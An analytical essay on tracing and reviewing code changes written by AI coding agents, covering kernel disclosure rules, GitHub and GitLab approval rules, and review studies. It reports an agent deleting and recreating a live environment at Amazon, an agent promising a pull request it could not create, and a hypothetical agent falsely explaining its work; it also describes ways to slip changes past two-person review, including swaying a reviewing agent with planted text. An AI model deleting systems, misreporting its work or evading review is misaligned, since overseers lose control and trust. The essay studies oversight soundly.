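Nobody has measured how many Linux kernel commits involved undisclosed AI use, because that requires knowing how many involved AI in total, and the project has counted only disclosures. Corbet found 706 commits tagged as involving AI in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. For Linux 7.3, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits were tagged, and that developers believe actual use is much wider. If AI helped with 40% of those commits, for example (an invented figure), three quarters of the AI-assisted commits lacked the tag. The tagged share roughly doubled within months, but the counts don't show whether contributors used AI more or disclosed it more.

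Corbet found that one of the biggest reasons people left out the disclosure tag was that they didn't know about the rule requiring it. Others left it out on purpose, and at least one maintainer removed it from patches before applying them, so a contributor's disclosure might not have reached the final commit.

Contributors also had a reason not to disclose that they had used a tool. Under the kernel's guidelines, a maintainer who learns that a tool generated a patch may reject it outright, review it later than human work or demand extra tests. Those are sensible powers for an overloaded reviewer, but a contributor who says nothing avoids all of them, and nobody will find out unless the patch looks odd. A proposed addition to the kernel's submission guide, *[PATCH] docs*, warned that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work", but many contributors probably thought that including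 it was more likely to get their patch rejected.

Outside the kernel, most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted contributions from language models, according to Posch (2026) in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, which gives no count. QEMU, a computer emulator, had a policy in August 2025 that essentially banned them. LLVM allows them if a person answers for the code, and asks contributors to label work that contains a substantial amount of generated content.

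The author line means different things under these policies. In LLVM, it names the person accountable for the code, even if a model wrote it. In a project that bans AI-written code, it also implies that no model wrote the patch, which maintainers can't reliably check. A ban may well reduce the number of AI-written patches, but it also gives anyone who still submits one a strong reason to hide that a model wrote it, which makes the record less accurate for the patches that get through.

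### Six months later

Suppose the shop's checkout fails one evening in November. Customers' requests have piled up while the system waits thirty seconds for a bank that isn't answering. An investigator finds the commit from May and wants to know how it came about.

She can probably establish who asked for the change. The Requested-by line names Falk, and the signature shows that Falk, or something with access to her key, made the commit. The hosting platform's log is better evidence than either, because the platform authenticates the account that uploads a commit. If the agent had run on an autonomous trigger, nobody would have asked for this particular change, and she would need the name of whoever set up the trigger, which few commits would contain.

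The Agent-Model line gives her the model's name, as long as software filled it in and the agent didn't guess. She still may not be able to repeat what happened, because the vendor could have withdrawn the model since May, and even the same model can give different answers to the same request.

The commit doesn't show what the agent had read. The session log might show that it opened the checkout code and one customer complaint, but never the settings that limit how many requests can wait at once. That would largely explain the outage. If the agent's instructions were in the repository, Git can also show her how they read in May. If the agent used a memory stored elsewhere, that memory may have changed since, and she can be sure what it contained only if the log includes a copy.

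Her hardest question is why the agent chose thirty seconds. The commit message gives a reason for a longer wait, which is that some banks are slow at busy times. It doesn't show whether that reason came from Falk, came from measurements or was the agent's guess. The log could settle that. It might also contain the agent's reasoning about the number, which is useful evidence but may not accurately explain why the agent chose it. Without a log, she or an agent can only infer a reason from the code.

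The kernel's rules for bug fixing advise writing a fix in the same session that found the bug, because this generally leads to better and more accurate fixes while the model's "reasoning context remains present". This is a small piece of evidence for how much is lost when a session ends, since that context will still exist in November only if someone saved it.

After six months, a human author may also have forgotten why she picked thirty, or have left the company. A complete log from May could be more reliable than her memory, so a team that keeps its agents' logs may know more about why changes were made than it did when people wrote everything. But the logs can contain customer data and passwords, and a company may have good reasons to delete them after a few weeks. The Agent-Session line will then probably point to a deleted log by the time somebody needs it.

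### Which uses of attribution survive

You can still trace a change to the account that submitted it if the agent has its own account and some field or log links that account to a requester. This depends more on the platform's records than on the author line, but it doesn't require a human author.

Reviewing every change by one author can work better for an agent than for a person. If the shop learns that examplemodel-3.1 often mishandles timeouts, it can list every commit with that model's trailer and check them in an afternoon. A human developer's habits are less uniform, and few managers would order a review of everything she had written. But the search finds only commits that carry the trailer. Suppose the model wrote 1,000 commits and made the mistake in 2% of them, or 20. If only 400 have the trailer, and the mistake is equally common in the rest, the review will cover about 8 of the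 20. The shop therefore can't assume that commits without the trailer are safe.

The kernel's experience may be too pessimistic a guide for companies. The kernel relied on thousands of volunteers and outside employees to report their own tools, though they had little to gain from doing so. A company that runs its own agents can have the software around the agent write the trailers, and can refuse any commit from the agent's account that lacks them. This won't identify code that a developer pastes in from a chatbot on her phone, but it covers most of what an agent does on its own.

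Of the author line's uses, finding someone to ask why a change was made has weakened most. During the 2025 debate, the kernel developer Al Viro said that for any patch, whatever its origin, "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". Hildenbrand feared that contributors who couldn't explain a patch would pass his questions on to the tool that had written it. A sign-off identifies someone a reviewer can question, but it can't ensure that this person knows the answer.

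In October 2026, Torvalds posted patches for an old performance problem that appears when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot, he said that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and that he ran the benchmarks. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations overlap in a certain order. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before. Shutsemau may be the better person to ask about that code, whatever name ends up on the author line.

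## Are proposer and approver still separate when an agent works with a person's permissions?

Suppose the shop's agent opens the pull request for the thirty-second wait under its own account, and Ines Falk, who asked for the change, approves it. The platform records one account as the proposer and another as the approver, so the change passes. But Falk decided both that the checkout should wait longer and that the agent had done the job well enough, so only one person's judgement went into the change.

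For a dishonest employee, this is easier than recruiting an accomplice. Falk only has to word her request so that the agent carries it out, and if it refuses, she can reword it. Even if Falk is honest, she is the person least likely to notice that a thirty-second wait was a bad idea.

The loophole is a side effect of giving the agent its own account to keep the log accurate. If the agent had used Falk's account, the platform would have treated the pull request as hers and refused to count her approval. GitHub and GitLab each identify the agent correctly and still stop the person who requested the change from acting as the second person.

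### How GitHub and GitLab exclude the requester

Copilot is GitHub's own coding agent. When Falk gives it a task, it works on a separate branch, and its commits name her as co-author, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. It then opens a pull request and requests her review. She can approve it, but GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says her approval doesn't count toward the number the repository requires. If the shop requires one approval, a colleague has to give it.

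When Copilot's coding agent was still in preview, GitHub didn't let the requester approve the agent's changes. The current rule is slightly better because Falk can record that she has checked the result, though the required approval must still come from someone else. Her uncounted approval would matter under the top level of SLSA, which requires two trusted persons to agree to a change that an agent uploads.

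GitHub's rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals. It is also specific to Copilot, and GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, working in repositories too. Some vendors leave approval rules to their customers. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent called Charlie, advises teams to configure GitHub so that each pull request needs one approval from a list of trusted humans. This guarantees that a human approves, but Falk would be on the list, and the setting would let her approve work she asked Charlie to do.

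GitLab's solution, called composite identity, has two parts, the first of which limits what an agent can do. When an agent sends GitLab a request, it presents a token that belongs to its service account but also contains the user ID of the person who started the agent. GitLab allows the action only if both that person and the service account have access. According to GitLab's user documentation, *Composite identity*, the more restrictive of their two roles applies. If Falk is a Maintainer and the service account has the lower role of Developer, the agent gets a Developer's permissions. If Falk can open the payments and website projects and the service account belongs to the website and documentation projects, the agent can open only the website project.

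This stops Falk from using the agent to reach something she couldn't reach herself, but she could still approve the agent's work. The second part is meant to prevent that. GitLab puts her name in some fields of the record and the agent's in others, depending on which check reads the field. *Composite Identity*, GitLab's guide for its own developers, describes which name goes where.

| Field | Who it names | Why |
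|---|---|---|
| Merge request author | Falk | GitLab by default stops authors from approving their own merge requests |
| Git committer | Falk | A project can also stop committers from approving, but has to turn this on |
| Git author | The agent's service account | Shows that the agent produced the code |
| Audit log | The service account, "on behalf of" Falk | Lets an investigator find both |

GitLab's developers kept Falk as the merge request's author because, the guide explains, she could have approved it herself if they had named the agent instead. This let the existing check against self-approval cover changes made by an agent without being altered.

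The user documentation defends this by claiming that prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing it yourself for compliance with frameworks such as SOC 2, Sarbanes-Oxley and ISO 27001. The claim is doubtful as a description of authorship, since Falk may not understand code that she only asked for, but it works much better as a rule about approval. Separation of duties is supposed to ensure that a change doesn't depend on one person's intention, and the intention here is Falk's whether she or the AI system wrote the code.

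GitHub has been moving toward the same view. Since June 2026, a search for Falk's pull requests also returns those Copilot opened at her direction (GitHub, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026).

GitLab documents one large gap, which occurs when an agent starts on an autonomous trigger. No person made the request, so the service account becomes both author and committer. Suppose Falk sets up an agent to repair failing tests every night. Its merge requests don't carry her name, so neither of GitLab's checks stops her from approving them. The agent's access is also less restricted, because its token doesn't include a human user and only the service account's role limits what it can do.

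### The Cost Explorer interruption

Both repairs depend on a merge request that somebody has to approve. In December 2025, an agent at Amazon changed a live system directly.

The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had allowed its coding agent Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud resources that the service ran on. This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

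According to the newspaper, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers went ahead without the second person's approval they would normally have needed. A senior AWS employee, whom GeekWire quotes from the report, said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention and described two such outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* identifies the tool involved in the second outage as Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools.

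Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. (A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) The company said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

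An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless a user configures it otherwise, but that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covered access by an agent.

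The two accounts differ more on blame than on events. Amazon conceded that its AI tool was involved, but CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that the company called this a coincidence. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address whether anyone should have given a second approval.

According to the Financial Times, Amazon had a rule that separated duties, but the agent's changes bypassed it. If a company regards an agent as part of the engineer, the agent's decision to delete something looks like a step in the engineer's work rather than a proposal for another person to judge. The remedy is to require a second person to approve what the agent is about to do.

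If Amazon's description of the incident is accurate, separation of duties had already failed before anyone started Kiro, because anyone with the role Kiro used could have deleted the environment without a second person's approval. A narrower role would fix this, and it would protect the system from careless people as well as from agents.

A person could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but few engineers would delete a whole environment to fix an ordinary fault, so a role that is too broad can go unnoticed for years while only people use it. Amazon was relying on its engineers' restraint without having written it down as a rule, and the agent inherited their permissions without necessarily having that restraint. Amazon's decision to add peer review also fits the newspaper's account rather well, because peer review adds a second person, whereas the fix for a misconfigured role is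 to narrow it. This is only weak evidence, because peer review was one of several safeguards and a cautious company might have added it anyway.

Kiro's requests for authorisation wouldn't have provided the second person who was missing. When an operator approves her agent's request, she is approving work she started herself. Her approval may catch a bad mistake, but it's no more independent than Falk's approval of the thirty-second wait.

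Amazon's retail business had a similar argument a few weeks later. In March 2026 Ars Technica described, in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of outages. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune also cites a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. A senior engineer's sign-off separates proposer from approver only if that engineer didn't ask for the change.

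### What inherited permissions leave open

On 1 December 2026, AWS previewed a service that gives each agent a separate identity and limits its access to what its user already has. The separate identity would make the log more accurate than treating the agent as an extension of its operator. The service would not, by itself, have prevented the Cost Explorer interruption, because the engineer's role already included permission to delete the environment. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) makes the general point that an agent running under a broad role inherits that role's access, whatever the agent's identity is called.

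GitLab's version is stricter when the service account has a smaller role than the person, because the agent gets only the permissions that both have. If an engineer may read, edit, deploy and delete, but the agent's own account may only read and edit, the agent can only read and edit. If somebody gives the agent's account all the engineer's permissions to save trouble, the agent can also deploy and delete.

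Even a well-chosen overlap only limits what one person and her agent can do together, and doesn't require anyone else's approval. For an action such as deleting a production environment, the system has to refuse both of them until a second person approves.

### A criterion that counts people

Counting accounts doesn't show whether proposer and approver are separate. A test that works in most cases is whether every part of a change, in its final form, has the approval of a person who did not direct that part.

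A person directs a change if she writes it, asks an agent for it, or writes the instructions that the agent acts on. She also directs whatever else the agent does in response, including things she didn't expect. If Falk asks for a longer wait and the agent also rewrites the code for refunds, she can't be the independent approver of the refund code, even though she never mentioned it. Otherwise she could approve changes made in response to a vague request that she couldn't approve if she had asked for them explicitly.

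The deletion at Amazon fails this test in both the newspaper's account and the company's. The engineers directed whatever Kiro did, and neither account mentions anyone else approving the deletion.

Suppose that Falk and her colleague Joel Brandt each have an agent, and the two agents approve each other's pull requests. Brandt hasn't seen Falk's change, even though the shop would find two different owners if it traced the accounts. To slip something past him, Falk would only have to get it past his agent, perhaps by adding text to the pull request to sway the agent. The change fails the separation requirement because no person has approved it, however much the shop relies on AI reviewers for other purposes.

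Inherited permissions can hide this arrangement. Brandt can approve changes, so an agent that uses his credentials can approve them in his name, and the log will show a human approval. The shop could exclude the right to approve from any credentials that agents use. It could also require something for approval that the agent can't supply, such as a touch on a physical security key.

The case is simpler when one person runs several agents. If Falk has ten agents with ten accounts, there are 90 ways to pick one as proposer and another as approver, but both agents always act for her. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes thousands of autonomous agents writing every line of an Amazon product. If one engineer directed that many agents, their approvals of each other's changes would still not involve a second person. If two engineers each directed half, either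 could approve what the other's agents had produced.

GitLab's developer guide advises against letting several AI features share a service account, because the same user might then appear to create and review a merge request, which would make the log confusing. But separate accounts can make it look as if different people proposed and approved a change when one person controls both accounts, so a log meant to show separation also needs to name that person.

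### Changes after approval, and changes nobody asked for

An agent can also change a pull request after someone has approved it. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (March 2026) announced that people could mention Copilot in an existing pull request and have it fix a failing test or respond to a review comment. By default, Copilot pushes the new commits straight to the pull request's branch.

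Suppose Falk writes a pull request by hand, Brandt approves it, and Falk then asks Copilot to fix a failing test. The new commit is part of the final change, but Brandt hasn't approved it. If the shop has turned on GitHub's existing option to cancel approvals when the content changes, Brandt has to review the pull request again.

The case is harder if Brandt asks for the fix. Suppose Falk had Copilot open the pull request, and Brandt, while reviewing it, tells Copilot to rewrite one function and then approves the pull request. GitHub's documented rule discounts the approval of the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. That was Falk, so Brandt's approval apparently still counts, even though he directed the last commit. A dishonest reviewer could use this to add his own code to a colleague's pull request and approve it.

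Under the criterion, Brandt can approve everything except the function he had Copilot rewrite. Falk didn't direct that part, so she can approve it, and together they can cover the whole change. GitHub won't count her approval, but she can still read the function before anyone merges the pull request. If the shop wants GitHub to guarantee this review, it needs a third person.

GitLab can enforce the stricter version, but only in projects that turn on the setting that bars a merge request's committers from approving it. In those projects, if Brandt starts an agent that pushes a commit through Git, GitLab names him as the committer and no longer accepts his approval. This is the practical reason for recording the committer separately from the merge request's author. The author field shows who started the change, and the committer field can show who joined in later.

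Nobody requests each run of a scheduled agent, but somebody wrote its instructions. In June 2026, GitHub introduced automations, which are scheduled and event-driven runs of Copilot. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for failing tests every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, GitHub attributes such a pull request to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve it. If Falk set up the nightly repairs, Brandt has to approve each pull request.

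This closes the gap that GitLab leaves open, and a GitLab team can imitate it manually. GitLab's audit log records when someone creates, updates or deletes an automation's trigger, so the team could use it to find whoever set the automation up and have a different person approve what it produces. The ordinary approval check would not enforce this.

GitHub's answer also has a weakness, because a second person reviews each result of an automation but nobody else has to approve the standing prompt beforehand. Anyone who can write to a repository can create an automation there, and only its creator can see it, so even the repository's administrators can't. GitHub stores automations outside Git, so creating or changing one doesn't require a pull request. Colleagues can read the prompt in the session record once the automation has run.

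The person who creates an automation also isn't always the one who decides what the agent does. An automation can start when someone opens an issue (a written report of a problem or a request). Suppose Falk creates an automation that tries to fix every new issue, and Brandt opens an issue that describes in detail the change he wants. Copilot writes the change, and GitHub attributes the pull request to Falk. Because Brandt isn't the creator, the documented rule lets him approve a change that he specified himself. By default, automations ignore issues from people without write access, but this doesn't stop Brandt, who has it.

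Since August 2026, a comment can also start an automation (GitHub, 2026). Whether the commenter can approve the result depends on what the comment contains. If Brandt types only a fixed phrase that Falk chose as the trigger, he has decided when the agent runs but not what it does, so he can reasonably approve the result. If he adds a paragraph explaining what he wants and the agent follows it, he has directed the change, and the shop needs someone else to approve it.

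## Does review by a second person still catch mistakes in changes that agents write?

If the shop closes these gaps, someone who didn't direct a change must always approve it, so neither an agent nor its requester can act alone. But review is also meant to catch mistakes, and an independent reviewer can approve a bad change in good faith. There is little evidence that people catch agents' mistakes, and most of it measures whether anyone reviewed a change, not what the reviewer found.

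### What a reviewer relies on

When Joel Brandt reviews a change that Ines Falk wrote by hand, he relies on a lot besides the code. He knows that she thought about every line, knows her usual mistakes, and can ask her why she chose thirty seconds.

When an agent writes a change, Brandt may be the first person to read it. Falk may have looked at the result before passing it on, but the pull request doesn't show whether she did. His opinion of her helps him judge the request but not the code, and he can learn little from a confident answer by the agent. He has to rely on the code, tests that the agent probably also wrote, and his own reasoning.

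Reviewers also report basing their initial trust on different things when AI wrote the change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. For human work, 78% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust, and 73% said the author's familiarity with that part of the code did. For AI-authored work, 58% said they were influenced by the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32% by the tool's reputation.

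Respondents still looked for a person to trust, but the person who prompted the AI is a poor replacement for an author. When the logic is difficult, 71% would ask a human author to clarify it, but only 50% would ask the prompter. One respondent wrote that with generated code, "there's no author intent to appeal to".

Reviewers say they rely more on their own reasoning when an AI wrote the change. Rahman and colleagues asked them what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human-written changes, 41% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour, and 29% chose their own ability to reason through the critical cases. For AI-authored changes, 24% chose tests and 55% chose their own reasoning. If one part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 44% would block an AI-authored change until someone resolved the question, compared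 with 19% for a human-written one.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, evidently draws on the same survey, so it adds detail but not independent confirmation. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once the automated tests had passed. The gap between human and AI changes was widest for refactors, which reorganise code and should leave its behaviour unchanged. For these, 52% were likely to accept a person's change and 20% an AI's. Few were likely to accept unexplained changes to security-sensitive code from either, with 8% accepting a person's and 5% an AI's.

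Respondents were describing their own reviewing, and the questionnaire always asked about human authors first, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. If reviewers were as strict in practice as they say, agents' changes would get at least as much human attention as changes written by people.

### How often a person reviews an agent's change

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted reviews of pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They started from AIDev, a large dataset that separates pull requests opened by coding agents from those opened by people. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person or an agent had left a review comment on it.

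Of 33,596 agent pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest, people alone reviewed 10%, and both took part in the remaining 31%. (The paper's text gives 40% for that last group, but its table and counts give 31%.) Overall, about one agent pull request in six had a recorded review by a person.

Maintainers' apparent neglect of agents' work mostly disappeared when Duma and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests within the repositories that had both.

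| | Agent pull requests, all popular repositories | Agent pull requests, shared repositories | Human pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a recorded review | 39% | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by agents only (share of those reviewed) | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| Reviewed by people only (share of those reviewed) | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Reviewed by both (share of those reviewed) | 31% | 34% | 22% |
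| Any recorded human part (share of all) | 16% | 30% | 31% |

The two comparisons differ because they cover different repositories. The 9,616 agent pull requests in shared repositories are part of the 33,596. The other 23,980 come from repositories with no human pull requests in the sample, and 74% of those pull requests had no recorded review. Many of these repositories may belong to one person who runs an agent and merges whatever it produces, though the study doesn't establish that. The 61% figure is therefore a poor guide to how an established team treats an agent's work.

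In the shared repositories, people took part in reviews about equally often whether a human or an agent wrote the change. But people were the only reviewers on a quarter of the reviewed human pull requests and 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone who writes such an instruction may have read the code closely, or may only have passed on an error message.

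Unrecorded review limits both comparisons. If a maintainer reads every line and merges without commenting, the study counts no review, so people may have read far more of these changes than the table shows. The study can also overcount review, because it treats a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

The trend over time is more worrying. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source repositories for AI research and development from early 2024, before developers there used coding agents, to June 2026. It counted formal reviews by a person other than the author. The review rate for pull requests with no sign of AI use stayed at about 80% throughout. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. Among the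 developers who showed the heaviest automation ("fleet operators"), the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so the difference from other developers is partly due to the kind of developer who joins this group.

Human reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on those that apparently didn't. Reviewers may be giving human-written changes less attention because they have to read agents' changes too. There are other possible explanations for the second decline, such as AI use that the study failed to detect.

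When people comment on an agent's code, the conversation tends to run longer. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations about specific pieces of code in 300 GitHub projects. Only 6,519 of them involved a person reviewing an agent's code. Those conversations averaged about two comments, 11.8% more than when a person reviewed human code. Some of the extra length was wasted. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, but admitted that it couldn't create one only after the reviewer asked where it was.

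Requests to understand a change also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code (17%) than on human code (31%), which fits the survey. Asking fewer questions could let more mistakes through, because a developer who has to explain her code sometimes notices a mistake that the reviewer overlooked. Zhong and colleagues classed code as an agent's only if an agent's account had opened the pull request, so anything an agent wrote and a person submitted counts as human code.

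### Do reviewers find the defects?

None of these studies measured whether reviewers found the defects. Comment counts don't show this, because a reviewer can leave ten remarks about naming and miss the bug. Researchers could measure it with an experiment in which they know beforehand which changes are wrong.

The closest study to this question is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). Its 385 participants each reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to one piece of code. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

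That seems inconsistent with the survey, in which 65% of respondents said they trusted AI-authored changes less. Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they believe, or distrust may make them look for longer without helping them find more. A small laboratory study from 2024 suggests that labelling machine-generated code may help. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the study's 28 participants were unreliable at recognising such code unaided. Rahman and colleagues, citing the same study, report that participants who knew a language model had written the code did more of some kinds of checking and performed better. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change.

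The larger experiment varied who the code was labelled as written by, but not who actually wrote it, so it tested whether reviewers judge code differently when they think an AI wrote it. It didn't test whether agents make mistakes that are harder to see, though many reviewers think they do. In the survey, 158 people said that AI-authored changes were harder to approve. Of these, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, and 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. An experiment could give reviewers real mistakes by both agents and people and count how many of each they catch, but nobody seems to have published one.

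The result about complexity may matter more for now. About a quarter of those 158 respondents complained about the size and volume of AI-authored changes, which can touch many files at once. If agents' pull requests are more complex than people's, reviewers will probably accept more wrong code, whoever they think wrote it.

### Amazon's sign-off rule

A company could respond by assigning more experienced reviewers. Amazon reportedly decided to do so in March 2026, after a series of failures on its shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes one outage in which more than 22,000 users reported problems and customers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week.

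Amazon's retail engineers met on 10 March to discuss the outages. The contributing factors listed in the briefing note, which Ars Technica quotes, included new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly wrote to staff that the meeting would help introduce new guardrails. One would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

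Amazon disputed most of this. In a rebuttal the next day, it said that only one incident had involved an AI tool, and that the cause was a user error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to have a broader impact than they should have. It also told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The best-known example of such a rule may therefore have been a proposal that Amazon never adopted, or one that the newspaper misunderstood.

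The one incident that involved AI still helps show what requiring senior sign-off could achieve. According to Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a commentary on both of Amazon's rebuttals, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool that relied on outdated internal documentation. Amazon says that no AI-written code was involved, so a reviewer looking for faulty AI-written code would have found none. But a senior engineer who knew that the documentation was out of date might have stopped the change. This is the best argument for senior sign-off, because a junior engineer and an AI tool are both likely to lack this kind of knowledge.

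Senior engineers are scarce. After the Kiro incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, and Quinn objected that this required the people the company had been laying off by the thousands. His objection is stronger against a rule that only senior engineers can satisfy. In a hypothetical team, eight junior engineers each make two changes a day, and two senior engineers split the reviews, spending twenty minutes on each. Reviewing takes each senior engineer two hours and forty minutes a day. If agents triple the juniors' output, it takes eight hours. The senior engineers would probably read faster while still signing off on every change.

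### Approving the same kind of thing all day

Even a reviewer with enough time may get worse at the job. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who have to approve agents' actions over and over do well at first, then passably, and that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*).

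Brandwine compared them to staff in an emergency room full of beeping machines. A new employee runs to every alarm, but after enough false alarms she slows down, and eventually she ignores one that matters. He has been speaking since 2017 about this "normalization of deviance", in which people skip a precaution, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes normal.

Brandwine was talking about approving an agent's individual actions, which can take seconds, whereas reviewing a pull request takes more thought. He offered analogies, not measurements. But his argument depends only on a long run of approvals in which nothing goes wrong, and better agents make those runs longer. A reviewer who finds a defect in every tenth change has a reason to keep looking, but if only one change in fifty has a defect, she may go weeks without finding any.

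Software doesn't necessarily get worse when reviewers miss a larger share of defects. Suppose again that developers leave a defect in 10% of changes and reviewers miss 30% of defects, so that 3 changes in every 100 reach production with a defect. If an agent leaves a defect in only 2% of changes and bored reviewers miss 60% of them, the figure falls to 1.2 in every 100. But if the agent also makes three times as many changes, 3.6 defects reach production in the time it used to take for 3 to do so.

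Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells services for running agents and customers can run more agents if a person doesn't have to approve each step. As an alternative, Brandwine proposes keeping a named person responsible for everything an agent does, with narrow permissions, automated guardrails and complete logs. That may make people more careful about what they let agents do, but a person or a tool still has to find the mistakes.

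### When the agent's account is wrong

Reviewers normally presume that the author did her best and described her work truthfully. If Falk writes that she tried a simpler fix and it didn't work, Brandt believes her. That presumption is less safe with an agent, which may offer to do things it can't, like the one that promised a separate pull request. One respondent in the survey by Rahman and colleagues trusted only the code, not any evidence generated by a language model.

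Ordinary review is badly suited to catching a misleading explanation, because Brandt looks for errors in the code he is given. Suppose an agent drops a good solution, submits a mediocre one with no errors, and gives a false explanation of why nothing better was possible. Brandt would have to attempt the better solution himself to find out. Some reviewers already do something similar. In the survey, 21% said they check difficult logic in AI-authored changes by rewriting at least part of it, compared with 11% for human-written changes.

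An easier precaution is to also check the agent's account of its work. For example, if the agent reports that a test couldn't run, Brandt can ask for the output of the failed run.

### Making agents' changes easier to review

A team can control what reaches its reviewers, even though it can't order them to stay alert. It can start by requiring smaller changes, since people in the experiment accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Reviewers already want them. In Rahman and colleagues' second paper, 51% of respondents said they put off or skip very large AI-authored pull requests that nobody has broken down into clear parts. Splitting a change is tedious for a person but takes an agent little effort, so a team can reasonably insist on it. The team can also send back anything outside the request, such as a rewrite of the refund code in a pull request about a timeout.

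Splitting a change into ten small pull requests means ten approvals, and a reviewer who sees only the parts can miss a problem in how they fit together. If Brandwine is right about repetition, a team that asks for smaller changes also needs to limit how many arrive. Some respondents proposed rules for this, including caps on open pull requests and a requirement to discuss a problem before submitting code for it.

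The requester can also attach evidence to the pull request. About a third of respondents said an explicit statement that someone can explain and maintain the change was among the most useful things to have with an AI-authored pull request, twice as many as for human work. About 13% chose a named maintenance owner, no more than for human work. Respondents also wanted evidence suited to the change. One suggested that a generated database change should come with the database's plan for running the query, the size of the table it was tried on, and a note on how to undo it.

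For the checkout, Falk could attach measurements of how long banks take to answer, and the result of a busy-hour test in which one bank never answers. That test would probably have exposed the pile-up of waiting customers before it caused an outage. Preparing the evidence would also make Falk the first person to study the change, so Brandt could go back to being the second. But Falk could ask the agent to write the statement and invent the measurements, so the shop should prefer evidence from its own test system. Reviewers are right to be wary of text alone. A vague or generic AI-generated description was the most common reason for putting off an AI-authored pull request, chosen by 65% of respondents.

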